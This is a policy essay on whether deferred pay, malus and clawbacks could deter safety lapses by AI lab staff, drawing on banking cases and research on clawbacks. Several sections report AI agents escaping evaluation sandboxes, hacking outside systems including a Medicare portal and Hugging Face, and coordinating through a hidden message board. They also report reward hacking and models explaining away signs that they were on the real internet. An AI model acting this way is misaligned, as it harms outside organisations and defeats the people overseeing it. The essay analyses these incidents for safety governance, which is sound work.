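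An AI company wouldn't have the FDIC as its receiver. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the people managing the company's estate would decide whether suing an engineer with $4 million was worth the cost, and she would be a minor target after a $1 trillion catastrophe. They might also want to keep her, since an experienced engineering team could be one of the few valuable assets left to sell.

### When the state cancels the pay

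Switzerland's government went further when UBS took over Credit Suisse with state support in March 2023. The finance ministry ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all outstanding bonuses for its executive board, half of those one level down and a quarter of those two levels down. About 1,000 employees lost CHF 62 million in total, according to a government factsheet.

Twelve of them challenged the order. In May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled in their favour, finding that the law did not allow the state to cancel bonuses permanently (*No bonus reductions for former CS Managers*, 2025). The court also said that nobody had shown that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks (Bloomberg, *Credit Suisse Bankers Shouldn’t Have Been Stripped of Bonuses, Court Says*).

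The Supreme Court overturned that decision in September 2026, and its ruling is final. It held that Article 10a of the Banking Act allows bonuses to be cancelled outright, and that the article is meant to prevent public money from funding unreasonable bonuses, according to cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*. The judges did not regard the cuts as a punishment, and noted that the bankers had been warned in their pay plans that they could lose their bonuses. UBS had repaid the state aid by then, but the court said merely delaying the bonuses would create "perverse incentives", according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at Swiss Top Court*.

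The ruling makes the state's threat credible, but the amounts were small. The average cut was CHF 68,000, and the order did not touch the cash pay of about CHF 1.4 million each that the same people had received in their last year. The cuts also depended on rank, so a careful manager lost the same percentage as a careless one at her level. She could protect her bonus only by making the whole bank less likely to need a rescue, and few people two levels below the board could do much about that.

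The Swiss Federal Department of Finance explained that Article 10a gives the state no power to recover bonuses the bank had already paid, because private law governs such claims. The department could only tell Credit Suisse to look into recovering what it had paid its top executives since 2019. By April 2024 the department thought such a clawback was unlikely to succeed, and the government wanted a new law for future cases, according to The Swiss Times' *Former CS executives do not have to pay back their bonuses* (2024).

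If a government rescued an AI company on these terms, employees who had sold their shares early would keep the money, while colleagues with unvested awards could lose them. Staff who expected such a rescue would have one more reason to sell as soon as they could.

Recovering pay seems easier when the trigger is simple. Before its collapse, Credit Suisse paid CHF 1.2 billion in cash bonuses to keep its dealmakers. UBS later contacted hundreds of bankers to recover part of this money, reportedly less than CHF 651 million, and offered some payment plans (Reuters, *UBS steps up efforts to recover cash from Credit Suisse defectors*, 2023). UBS presumably had to show little more than that a banker had left too soon. Proving that an engineer's skipped check caused a disaster would be much harder.

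Credit Suisse had also tied some bonuses to its AT1 bonds, a type of debt that can be written off when a bank gets into trouble. When the Swiss regulator ordered the bonds written down to nothing, the bonuses were wiped out too. Two former managers challenged this in the United States and lost, first in arbitration and then in a New York court, according to AWP's *UBS gewinnt US-Rechtsstreit um Boni für CS-Manager*. Even this automatic method has led to years of litigation. Other American suits are pending, and UBS is appealing a Swiss decision that revoked the write-down.

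### When the company survives but won't enforce

A solvent company can cancel or reclaim pay, but its board may not want to. If the directors had pressed for a fast release, they would be punishing an employee for doing what they asked. Hoffmann and colleagues' model assumes a version of this problem, in which shareholders want their bankers to take the risks.

Boards can also misjudge how well their staff are managing risk. Bebchuk and colleagues found that Lehman paid its top executives about $16 million in bonuses for 2007, partly for maintaining "strong risk controls". Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

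Others fear losing staff. Credit Suisse made an adjusted pre-tax loss of CHF 1.2 billion in 2022 but set aside CHF 1.0 billion for bonuses, half the previous year's total. The bank said in its pay report that this was the minimum needed to honour its contracts and keep the loss of key employees manageable. An AI company whose rivals were offering its researchers millions to leave would have at least as much reason to be lenient.

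Victims' lawsuits would make enforcement riskier still. Employers are generally liable for harm their staff negligently cause at work. If the engineer's company sued her for skipping the check, it would be publicly arguing that its employee had been negligent, which is what the victims would be trying to prove. She could reply that the company had offered her $20,000 to finish on schedule. A board facing billions of dollars in claims might well decide that recovering her $4 million wasn't worth the risk.

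Public anger can instead lead people to give up or return their pay. In November 2008, weeks after the Swiss state had rescued UBS, the bank's chairman announced that former senior employees had waived or repaid SFr70 million. *Former UBS managers hand back bonuses* reports that one of them, Peter Wuffli, gave up SFr12 million that his contract entitled him to. UBS still existed and could ask for the money, and the former employees had reputations to protect in a small country. It would be optimistic to expect the same from hundreds of engineers who had moved to other companies.

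### When nobody is left to collect

Some catastrophes would leave no working court and no company, creditor or government able to bring a claim. The engineer would know this in advance, so the threat to her pay would not deter her.

A $1 trillion disaster probably wouldn't do this by itself. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about sixteen times as much, by the estimate Friedman cites, and American courts kept working, though with long delays. The threat disappears in the outcomes that worry people most, such as human extinction or a collapse of government. So c tends to fall as the harm grows, and her check may be worth less to her when it guards against a $10 trillion catastrophe than against a $10 million accident.

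### Pay held by an outside trustee

An independent trustee could hold the deferred pay and invest it in something other than the company's shares, so that the money is still available if the company fails. An outside panel could decide whether to cancel an award, so the board couldn't quietly let someone off. The forfeited money could go to victims.

But replacing shares with a trust could weaken the deterrent. If a catastrophe destroys the company, the shares become worthless without anyone having to prove anything, which gives the engineer a $400 incentive to do the check. A trustee might instead hold $4 million in government bonds for her and cancel the payout only if a panel finds that she skipped the check. If she skips it, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 in 10,000, and she loses the money only if the panel also finds out. If the panel has a 50% chance of finding out, her expected loss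 is again $400. If the chance is only 20%, her expected loss is $160, a weaker incentive than the shares gave her.

A trustee is more useful for money that would otherwise leave the company. When an employee sold shares, the buyer's payment could go to the trustee, who would release it at the end of the holding period. The employee would no longer depend on one company's share price, but the money could still be clawed back. The trustee would also need copies of the safety logs, because a bankrupt company might not preserve them.

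Doing this for whole awards would be expensive. Companies usually pay in shares because shares don't require cash. Putting $4 million of bonds in trust for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would take about $21 billion. American tax rules add another difficulty. If creditors can't touch the money, the employee generally owes tax once her right to it no longer depends on further work, even if she could still lose it for misconduct. Companies often avoid this by leaving deferred pay open to their creditors. But then she would lose it in a bankruptcy however careful she had been, much as she would lose shares.

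### A claim for a public body

Legislators could instead give a public body its own right to recover pay after a company fails. The body wouldn't need the board's permission, and it could act even if the company's creditors preferred to settle.

The Dodd-Frank Act already lets the FDIC reclaim up to two years' pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for a large financial company's failure, and it can go back further in cases of fraud. This power applies only when the FDIC winds up the company under a special procedure. The FDIC dealt with Silicon Valley Bank under the ordinary rules for bank failures, so the power didn't apply.

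A similar law for AI companies would have to go further to affect the engineer. She isn't a senior executive, and if harm takes ten years on average to surface, only 18% of cases would come to light within two years of the lapse. The law would also have to cover money from share sales, and the Swiss experience suggests making that explicit.

The public body would still have to decide whom to pursue. After a disaster it would be under great pressure to punish somebody, and it might take money from careful staff along with everyone else, which would give engineers less reason to be careful. If the body had to prove individual fault, as the FDIC does, innocent people would be safer, but the cases could take years and cost more than the defendants owned. As a result, only a few people at the top might face a credible threat of clawback.

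### Limits on early share sales

Restricting share sales removes the need to collect anything, because staff who still hold their shares when the company fails lose the money automatically.

Bear Stearns and Lehman both had such limits, which generally stopped executives from selling an award for five years. But long-serving executives could sell older awards every year. Someone who had received equal awards for ten years could have sold half of them. Bear Stearns's top executives sold 8.1 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and held 6.8 million in 2008. Lehman's sold 23.5 million and held 18.8 million. These totals leave out one executive from each team who had left before 2008. Lehman also granted options that its executives could exercise early if the share price rose far enough, which usually happened within a year.

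A stricter rule would require people to keep most of their shares until they left, or for some years afterwards. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, suggested in 2009 that senior executives should keep most of their equity at least until retirement. An AI company could adopt this rule for the people who decide when to release a model. The rule would be harsh for an engineer who has nearly all her savings in one company and may need to sell shares to pay tax or buy a house. She would probably ask for more pay or work elsewhere.

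The rule would also not deter lapses that raise the share price, because a larger holding increases her gain from them as much as it increases her expected loss.

None of these fixes helps if the disaster leaves no functioning society. The trustee and the public body would be gone. Her shares and her bank account would both be worthless, so making her hold shares would give her no additional reason to fear the disaster.

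### What the threat is worth to the engineer

Suppose now that the engineer has sold her shares and a trustee holds the $4 million for four years under a harm trigger. Skipping the check would cost her at most $400 in expected pay. With an average delay of ten years, there is only a 33% chance that the harm surfaces in time. At a discount rate of 30%, money due in four years is worth 35% of its face value to her today. And suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone takes the money from her after a catastrophe. Then her expected loss is

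$400 × 0.33 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ $9

She gains $20,000 by skipping the check.

The 20% is invented, and it may be too high for money that has already left the company. The executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman returned none of their bonuses, Credit Suisse's former executives seem likely to keep theirs, and the FDIC's suit against Silicon Valley Bank's former leaders is unresolved. Changing the other assumptions doesn't make the threat effective either. At the lower discount rate of 5.7%, her expected loss is $21. If she received the money at once and somebody had to claw it back, her expected loss would be $17 at the 30% rate.

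Full collection would raise the $9 to $46. With collection at 20%, the trustee would need to hold almost $9 billion of her money before the threat outweighed her $20,000.

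## Which ordinary lapses can pay at risk still deter?

The threat to the engineer's pay is so weak mainly because the company can act only after a catastrophe, and any one skipped check is very unlikely to lead to one. A conduct trigger, which would let the company act on the skipped check itself whether or not harm followed, would make the threat far stronger.

### A trigger that doesn't wait for harm

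Suppose the company audits its test logs every month and finds 30% of skipped checks. It cancels pay in 70% of the cases it finds. At the engineer's earlier discount rate of 30% a year, her discount factor is again 0.35. If the company cancels an amount F, her expected loss from skipping the check is

0.30 × 0.70 × 0.35 × F = 0.0735 × F

This outweighs her $20,000 gain once F exceeds about $272,000, or 7% of her pay at risk.

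The result changes so much because skipping the check now raises the chance of a trigger by 30 percentage points, compared with 0.01 points under the harm trigger. The delay before any harm appears also stops mattering, since the audit can find the lapse within weeks. The company is probably still solvent, because nothing has gone wrong. Shavell's negligence rule also judges people by their conduct, but only after an accident.

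The calculation assumes that the audit never wrongly blames a careful engineer. If it did so 5% of the time, skipping the check would add only 25 points to her risk, and the forfeiture would have to be $327,000. Other changes matter more:

| Change from the basic case | Forfeiture needed | Share of her $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $272,000 | 7% |
| She discounts at 5.7% a year | $119,000 | 3% |
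| Company finds 10% of skipped checks | $816,000 | 20% |
| Company finds 2% | $4.1 million | 102% |
| Company cancels pay in 20% of the cases it finds | $952,000 | 24% |
| Company cancels pay in 4% | $4.8 million | 119% |
| She gains $200,000 by skipping | $2.7 million | 68% |
| She gains $500,000 by skipping | $6.8 million | 170% |

The scheme can still deter under fairly pessimistic assumptions about any one number, but it fails if several are bad at once. For example, if the company found 5% of skipped checks and acted on a fifth of those, it would need $5.7 million of pay at risk. The scheme also fails if the gain exceeds $294,000, as it would with a big enough launch bonus, because even the whole $4 million can't offset that.

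A panel would probably hesitate to take the full $4 million from someone over one missed check, even if the company threatened to do so every time. If that reluctance cut enforcement from 70% to 5%, the larger threat would be worth about $21,000 to the engineer, hardly more than the smaller one. Threatening the full amount would also leave an engineer who had already skipped one check with little to lose by skipping another.

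Pay at risk can therefore deter a lapse if someone is likely to find it soon and can trace it to one person or a small group. The forfeiture needed to deter the lapse must be no larger than the pay at risk, and the company must survive and be willing to impose it. The employee must also have known about the duty she broke. Several incidents in 2026 resembled the engineer's case, but few of the human lapses behind them met all these conditions.

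### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew the connection was open.

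This is almost exactly what the engineer's check is supposed to prevent, but nobody is known to have skipped one. Anthropic said that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, but did not say that this had been anyone's job. It admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration and had no process for verifying that the environment was sealed. There would therefore have been no clear breach to set off a conduct trigger.

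Discovery was also slow. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models. Delays of three and seven months fit easily within a four-year holding period, but a bigger problem is that the company might never have looked. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. If they would not have, an employee who left a connection open that spring could have estimated her chance of discovery at below 2%, the level at which even $4 million at risk stops being enough to deter her.

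Both problems have since become smaller. Anthropic's new rules require testers to verify that an environment is isolated before every evaluation, and the company says it follows them internally too. It has built software that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet. The software would reveal a skipped check only if the environment had an open connection and the model used it, so the company would still need to log the checks.

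Anthropic's two posts mention no loss of pay. The July post refers to a "blameless postmortem culture", which means investigating failures without punishing people for honest mistakes. Under that policy, the chance of enforcement is close to zero for most lapses. Anthropic could keep the policy for mistakes and still cancel the pay of someone who knowingly signed off a check she hadn't run. It couldn't do the same to Irregular's staff, because they work for another company. It could only penalise Irregular under the companies' contract and let Irregular decide how to handle its own staff.

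### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

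Although no employee chose the break-in, people at OpenAI chose to wait another four weeks before reporting it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical people to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

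A late notice is easy to prove, because the company's records show when it learned of the incident and when it gave notice. The company presumably also knows who handled the case. But Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for such incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures. An employee could reasonably have thought it responsible to check the facts first. Kwon apologised on the company's behalf, and no one is publicly known to have lost pay.

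OpenAI now says that it will notify the victim even before it fully understands an incident. It reported a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. If the company made 48 hours a formal deadline and named the person who had to meet it, late notice would be one of the easiest lapses to deter. If it found 90% of missed deadlines and the engineer's other numbers stayed the same, a forfeiture of $91,000 would offset a $20,000 gain. But someone who had missed the deadline might be tempted to send nothing, in the hope that the victim would never find out. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

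### The Hugging Face breach

People had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, its agents had been leaving one another messages since May in Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory this way and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to move through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

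On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took that copy of the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began using another vulnerability to get out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, which is fair in hindsight. But the staff on call did investigate, and OpenAI's account of their decision mentions no rule that required them to stop the test. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board. It is hard to call any of this a clear breach of duty, even though the consequences of the June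 decision became apparent within 23 days.

Putting their pay at risk might have made the staff on call more cautious, but only if they had thought the test might be dangerous. Unlike the engineer, who knows she is skipping a check and gains $20,000 by it, they are not known to have gained anything by letting the test run, and they seem to have misjudged the risk. If they had feared losing several hundred thousand dollars over a wrong decision, they might have stopped every test that produced an odd alert. It would be better to require staff to stop any test in which a model gets online without permission. Ignoring that rule would be a breach that a conduct trigger could cover.

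OpenAI is not publicly known to have cut anyone's pay over the breach. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company said they had violated policies on sensitive information, but did not say they had caused the breach. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

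The three researchers presumably lost their unvested shares when OpenAI fired them, so the company can enforce a conduct rule. It fired them a week after its security staff examined their phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI might be slower to punish a skipped safety check, because in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The 70% chance of enforcement in the engineer's case therefore seems more plausible if the engineer knowingly signed off on something false than if they were careless.

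The dispute also shows how staff might come to distrust a conduct trigger. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. One of them, Jasmine Wang, says the company fired her for opening an executive's email, using access she had once needed for work and couldn't get removed. If a company could also cancel millions of dollars for a loosely defined breach, its employees might be afraid to criticise it.

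OpenAI's staff had reason for this fear in 2024, when it emerged that the company's exit documents contained a clause about cancelling departing employees' equity. Sam Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never used the clause, and promised that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Clearly Freaked Out by Reaction to News*. That promise would make a clawback on vested shares hard to introduce. Malus on new awards would be easier, especially if the contract listed the duties and an outside panel heard the employee's side.

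### Model behaviour that nobody chose

Even well-enforced rules for staff would not have covered everything that went wrong, because the models did things nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI found that its training had accidentally rewarded some of this behavior. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the breach.

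Anthropic at first said its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models follow human intentions). It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, but it found no single cause in their training. Cancelling a researcher's pay because her model turned out this way would amount to a harm trigger. She could do little to reduce her risk of losing the money if she didn't know which of her choices would lead to the behaviour.

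But she could run checks that make such behaviour less likely. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on a task that may have been impossible looked for another way to finish it. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each task can be solved. A company could cancel the pay of someone who falsely recorded doing this check.

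Errors of judgement are harder to punish sensibly. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. A second reviewer could recheck a sample to find anyone who was dismissing flags without looking. But if every wrong dismissal cost reviewers money, they would have good reason to uphold every flag, including the mistaken ones. The reviewers also weren't solely to blame for the backlog, because by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them.

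### When a whole team is responsible

In many AI safety failures, several people each contribute a little, and the most important decision may be how much time to give them. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who resigned from his job on safety transparency at OpenAI, blames a culture that deals with problems only once they emerge. Punishing one engineer would do little to change that culture.

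The economist Bengt Holmström explained in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why shared responsibility weakens incentives. Suppose a team divides the value of its work among its members, and nobody can observe how much each one contributed. If one member takes more care, it costs her k and adds v to the total. The extra care is worthwhile if v is greater than k, but she receives only her share, s, of the benefit, so she takes the extra care only if s × v is greater than k. Everyone would have the right incentive only if each person's share were 100%, which is impossible because the shares add up to 100%.

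If ten engineers share a safety bonus equally, and a check that costs one of them $20,000 raises the bonus by $50,000, she gets only $5,000 of the increase, so she skips the check. Splitting a penalty also weakens the incentive to check. If the ten split the $272,000 forfeiture, each loses $27,200 when the company acts, and the engineer's expected loss from skipping her check falls from $20,000 to $2,000.

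Under Holmström's solution, all the members lose their reward if the team falls short, and the money goes to someone outside the team. The penalties can then add up to more than the damage. Each of the ten engineers would lose the full $272,000 if the audit found that any of them had skipped a check. The company wouldn't need to know who was responsible. The engineers, who can often see things that an auditor can't, would have a reason to make sure their colleagues did their checks.

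This group forfeiture works well only if most of the team is already careful, so it can help keep a team careful but gives people in a careless team very little reason to change. Suppose that each engineer has her own check to do and that the audit has an independent 30% chance of catching each skipped check. If two of an engineer's nine colleagues skip theirs, the team already has a 51% chance of being caught. Skipping hers adds about 15 percentage points instead of 30, so the forfeiture needed to deter her doubles to roughly $555,000. If all nine skip theirs, skipping hers adds only about one point, and even a $4 million forfeiture wouldn't deter her.

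Team-wide penalties are also unfair to careful people, who may demand compensation. Suppose a careful engineer has nine colleagues, each with a 2% chance of costing the team its pay at an audit, and the company enforces the penalty 70% of the time. She loses about $11,000 in expectation, at today's value, through no fault of her own. Colleagues might also cover for one another because they would all lose money. And if the company keeps the cancelled pay, it has a financial reason to find breaches, so the money should probably go elsewhere, such as to a fund for victims.

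For a simple task like confirming that a test is offline, a company can avoid most of these problems by making one named person responsible. She needs the authority to stop the test and enough time to do the check, or she will lose pay for a manager's refusal to wait.

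## Have clawbacks changed conduct where they have been used?

Economists have studied clawbacks at thousands of companies, but nearly all the evidence concerns senior executives and the accuracy of company accounts. That evidence is still useful here because an executive who inflates profits is in much the same position as the engineer who skips her check. Both know they are breaking a rule, gain from it soon, and may lose pay later if somebody finds out.

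### Company accounts

Many American companies adopted clawbacks before the law required them to. Their policies usually let the board reclaim executives' pay if misconduct had led the company to restate its accounts. Chan, Chen and colleagues followed 2,183 non-financial companies from 2000 to 2009 in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (2012). The number with a clawback policy rose from 18 in 2005 to 343 by 2009.

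These 343 companies eventually had to restate 11.9% of their annual accounts from the years before they adopted a clawback policy, and 1.3% of those from the years after. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because restatements were becoming rarer at other companies too. After allowing for this, the estimated effect of the policies was a fall of about 8 percentage points, or about 6 when each adopter was compared with a similar company that had no clawback.

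The companies that adopted clawbacks had been slightly more likely than others to misstate their accounts beforehand. This counts against the possibility that they were already honest and adopted clawbacks just to advertise it, in which case the policies wouldn't have changed anyone's behaviour.

A bigger weakness is that fewer restatements don't necessarily mean fewer errors. After companies adopted clawbacks, their auditors charged less and finished their reports sooner, so the auditors may also have found fewer errors. Executives who would lose pay after a restatement have a reason to argue that none is needed. The lawyer Cydney Posner describes an experiment with 112 senior finance officers. Its author suggested that executives may be "fighting restatements" to protect their pay. The SEC's current rule makes it less useful to argue that an error is minor, because the rule covers minor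 corrections as well as major ones.

A safety clawback would create the same temptation. If an engineer and her manager both lost pay whenever the company recorded a breach, they would have a reason to describe an open internet connection as a configuration problem. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the decision should decide whether an incident counts as a breach.

### Moving to what the clause doesn't cover

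Three years later, the same team looked at what managers did instead. An executive can raise reported profits through accounting choices, such as underestimating how many customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business itself, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The second method may harm the company more, but auditors rarely object to it and it doesn't lead to a restatement, so it doesn't trigger a clawback.

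*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar ones that hadn't. After adoption, the amount by which accounting choices inflated profits fell by about 2% of a company's assets. But spending on areas such as research, advertising and administration also fell, by about 2.4% of assets, and cash flow weakened. Among the adopters, 58% shifted from accounting choices to spending cuts to raise profits, compared with 30% of the other companies.

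Total manipulation seems to have risen slightly, but this result is statistically weak and gets weaker with controls for how executives were paid. The switch was concentrated in fast-growing companies and those whose shareholders traded in and out quickly, where missing a profit target is most damaging. Companies that cut spending this way had better profits and share returns for a while, but the gains disappeared after three years.

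This is probably the most worrying result for an AI company, which is also growing fast and has important deadlines. Suppose the company audits whether the engineer has isolated her tests but not how carefully she reads the logs afterwards. She still wants the $20,000 for finishing on schedule, so she might isolate the tests, then make up the time by skimming the logs and miss an agent probing the network. The company would record fewer skipped checks, but its tests might be no safer. The switch wouldn't always cancel the benefit, since some precautions matter much more than others, but the company would have to choose carefully which ones to audit.

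### What happened when clawbacks became compulsory

The effects of voluntary clawback policies are hard to measure because the companies that adopt them may differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. The SEC's Rule 10D-1 offers a better test because it required clawbacks at companies that had decided against them. Accounting researchers Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare those companies with others that already had a policy.

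The companies that had to change under the SEC's clawback rule hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results sooner, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). Their share prices rose by 1% to 2% around the SEC's main announcements about the rule. The team found no sign that boards had restructured pay to protect their chief executives, the way British banks did under long deferral, although Schonberger had expected it. Richter (2025) reports in *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting* that some companies tied more of the chief executive's pay to performance measures that the clawback covers.

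Audit fees fell after voluntary adoption and rose after compulsory adoption, and the researchers interpreted both changes as good news. They attributed the fall to auditors trusting companies more, and the rise to companies paying for closer scrutiny. Both explanations could be right, but fees are a poor measure of whether anyone is behaving better. The study of compulsory adoption is also a working paper, and Schonberger says the rule's full effect on misreporting won't be known for some time, because restatements often take years to emerge.

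Even so, the hiring is informative. Executives who could lose pay over other people's errors have a reason to prevent them and the budget to do it. An engineer can't hire a second engineer to check her work. If the same pattern held at an AI company, a clawback on the executive in charge of testing might improve the tests more than a clawback on the people who run them.

### Risk-taking

Clawbacks also seem to make companies more cautious. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with clawbacks have less volatile share prices. Three statistical methods gave the same result, which the paper attributes to more conservative investment and financial policies. Zhang's thesis, *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions*, found a similar fall in risk among 228 financial companies between 2007 and 2012, mostly at banks and brokers.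 That period is difficult to study because a bank that adopted a clawback in 2009 would probably have appeared less risky by 2012 even without it.

Volatility is also the wrong measure for the engineer's problem. A share price moves with sales, interest rates and rumours, and it would barely change if the chance of a catastrophe rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Lower volatility also doesn't always mean better decisions. Research spending is risky, so the cuts that Chan's team found could make a company look safer. An AI company that became more cautious in this way might delay a dangerous model, or it might drop an uncertain safety project.

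### Bankers' pay

Britain's bank pay rules are closer to what an AI regulator might impose, because they combine deferral with the power to cancel pay. In *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) studied the Remuneration Code of 2010 by comparing British banks with other companies. They looked at systemic risk, which is how much a company adds to the danger of a wider financial collapse and how badly such a collapse would hurt it. This risk rose for both groups after 2010, but less for the banks.

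The finding fits the purpose of the rules, but British banks faced other changes at the same time, including a new tax on their borrowing and tougher capital requirements. Yerramilli (2025), in a presentation to an FDIC research conference, argues that such "confounding effects" make it hard to attribute the result to the code. A study of the whole code also cannot separate the effect of malus from the effects of deferral or payment in shares.

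Kleymenova and Tuna also found that more chief executives left British banks without being forced out. Some may have wanted to avoid the rules. An AI engineer can leave more easily than a bank's chief executive, so a company that introduced strict terms on its own might lose people before it learned whether the terms worked.

Other evidence from banking suggests that a large personal stake isn't enough. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied nearly 100 American banks. They found no evidence that banks did better in the 2008 crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost a great deal of money.

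The study doesn't test clawback, because executives lost money when the share price fell, whether or not they had done anything wrong. It also covers only one crisis. But it supports two points from the engineer's case: a large shareholding gives someone more to gain from a gamble as well as more to lose, and the threat of a loss doesn't deter people from dangers they don't see.

### How often companies take the money back

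Companies and regulators have rarely used clawbacks, which is odd if clawbacks work by deterrence. *Where are the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, 2020) searched company filings for 2004 to 2019 and found 6,736 restatements, about 500 of which involved alleged misconduct. It could match only 15 restatements to a clawback that the company had started itself, and the SEC had forced another 24.

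The compulsory rule has made clawbacks somewhat more common, according to figures in National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026):

| Period | Restatements or companies reporting corrections | Clawbacks by companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2019 | 6,736 | 15 | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 289 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 235 | 8 | 3.4% |

The rate of clawbacks can be low even when boards are doing their job, because many corrections have no effect on anyone's bonus. In 2025, only 90 of the 235 companies indicated that they had needed to analyse whether executives owed money. The rate would also be low if clawbacks deterred misconduct, since boards would have less reason to use them.

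But that defence doesn't work for restatements involving alleged misconduct. Even after 2009, when the SEC began to use its own powers more seriously, companies reclaimed pay in only 7% of those cases. Most companies with a clawback policy reclaimed nothing after such a restatement. Christensen and colleagues found no sign that boards were quietly punishing people by paying them less. Companies were less likely to use a clawback if they had dismissed the chief executive or finance chief, so some boards may have regarded dismissal as punishment enough.

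The three researchers suspect that many policies are just for show, and that any good effects will fade as managers discover this. They may be right, but then the fall in restatements needs another explanation. Executives may have overestimated the risk of losing pay when the policies were new, or feared the publicity more than the loss of money. Boards may also have improved their controls when they adopted clawbacks.

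The earlier calculation for the engineer assumed that the company cancels pay in 70% of the cases it finds. If it acted in only 7% of them, it would have to cancel ten times as much, or about $2.7 million, to offset her $20,000 gain. That is two thirds of everything she has at risk, and a panel would be even less willing to cancel that much for one missed check.

The amounts companies recover can also be small. Macy's reclaimed $600,000 of executive bonuses in April 2025, after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years. The retailer blamed the false entries on one employee who handled the accounts for small deliveries. The SEC's rule required executives who hadn't made the entries to return money, but it didn't cover the employee responsible.

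### Wells Fargo

The best-known large recovery was at Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Branch employees were under heavy pressure to meet sales targets. On 8 September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the city of Los Angeles.

The board didn't cancel any executive's pay that day. At a hostile public hearing on 20 September, senators asked chief executive John Stumpf why the executives were keeping their money. A week later, the board cancelled $41 million of Stumpf's unvested shares and $19 million of those held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network. Stumpf retired abruptly in October, having given up more than $40 million (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Clawback provisions*, 2016). In April 2017, after an investigation by the independent directors,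 the board took another $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million in options from Tolstedt.

Together the two lost about $135 million. Only the $28 million was clawback in the strict sense. The rest was unvested shares or unexercised options, so malus, or something very like it, accounted for about four fifths of the loss.

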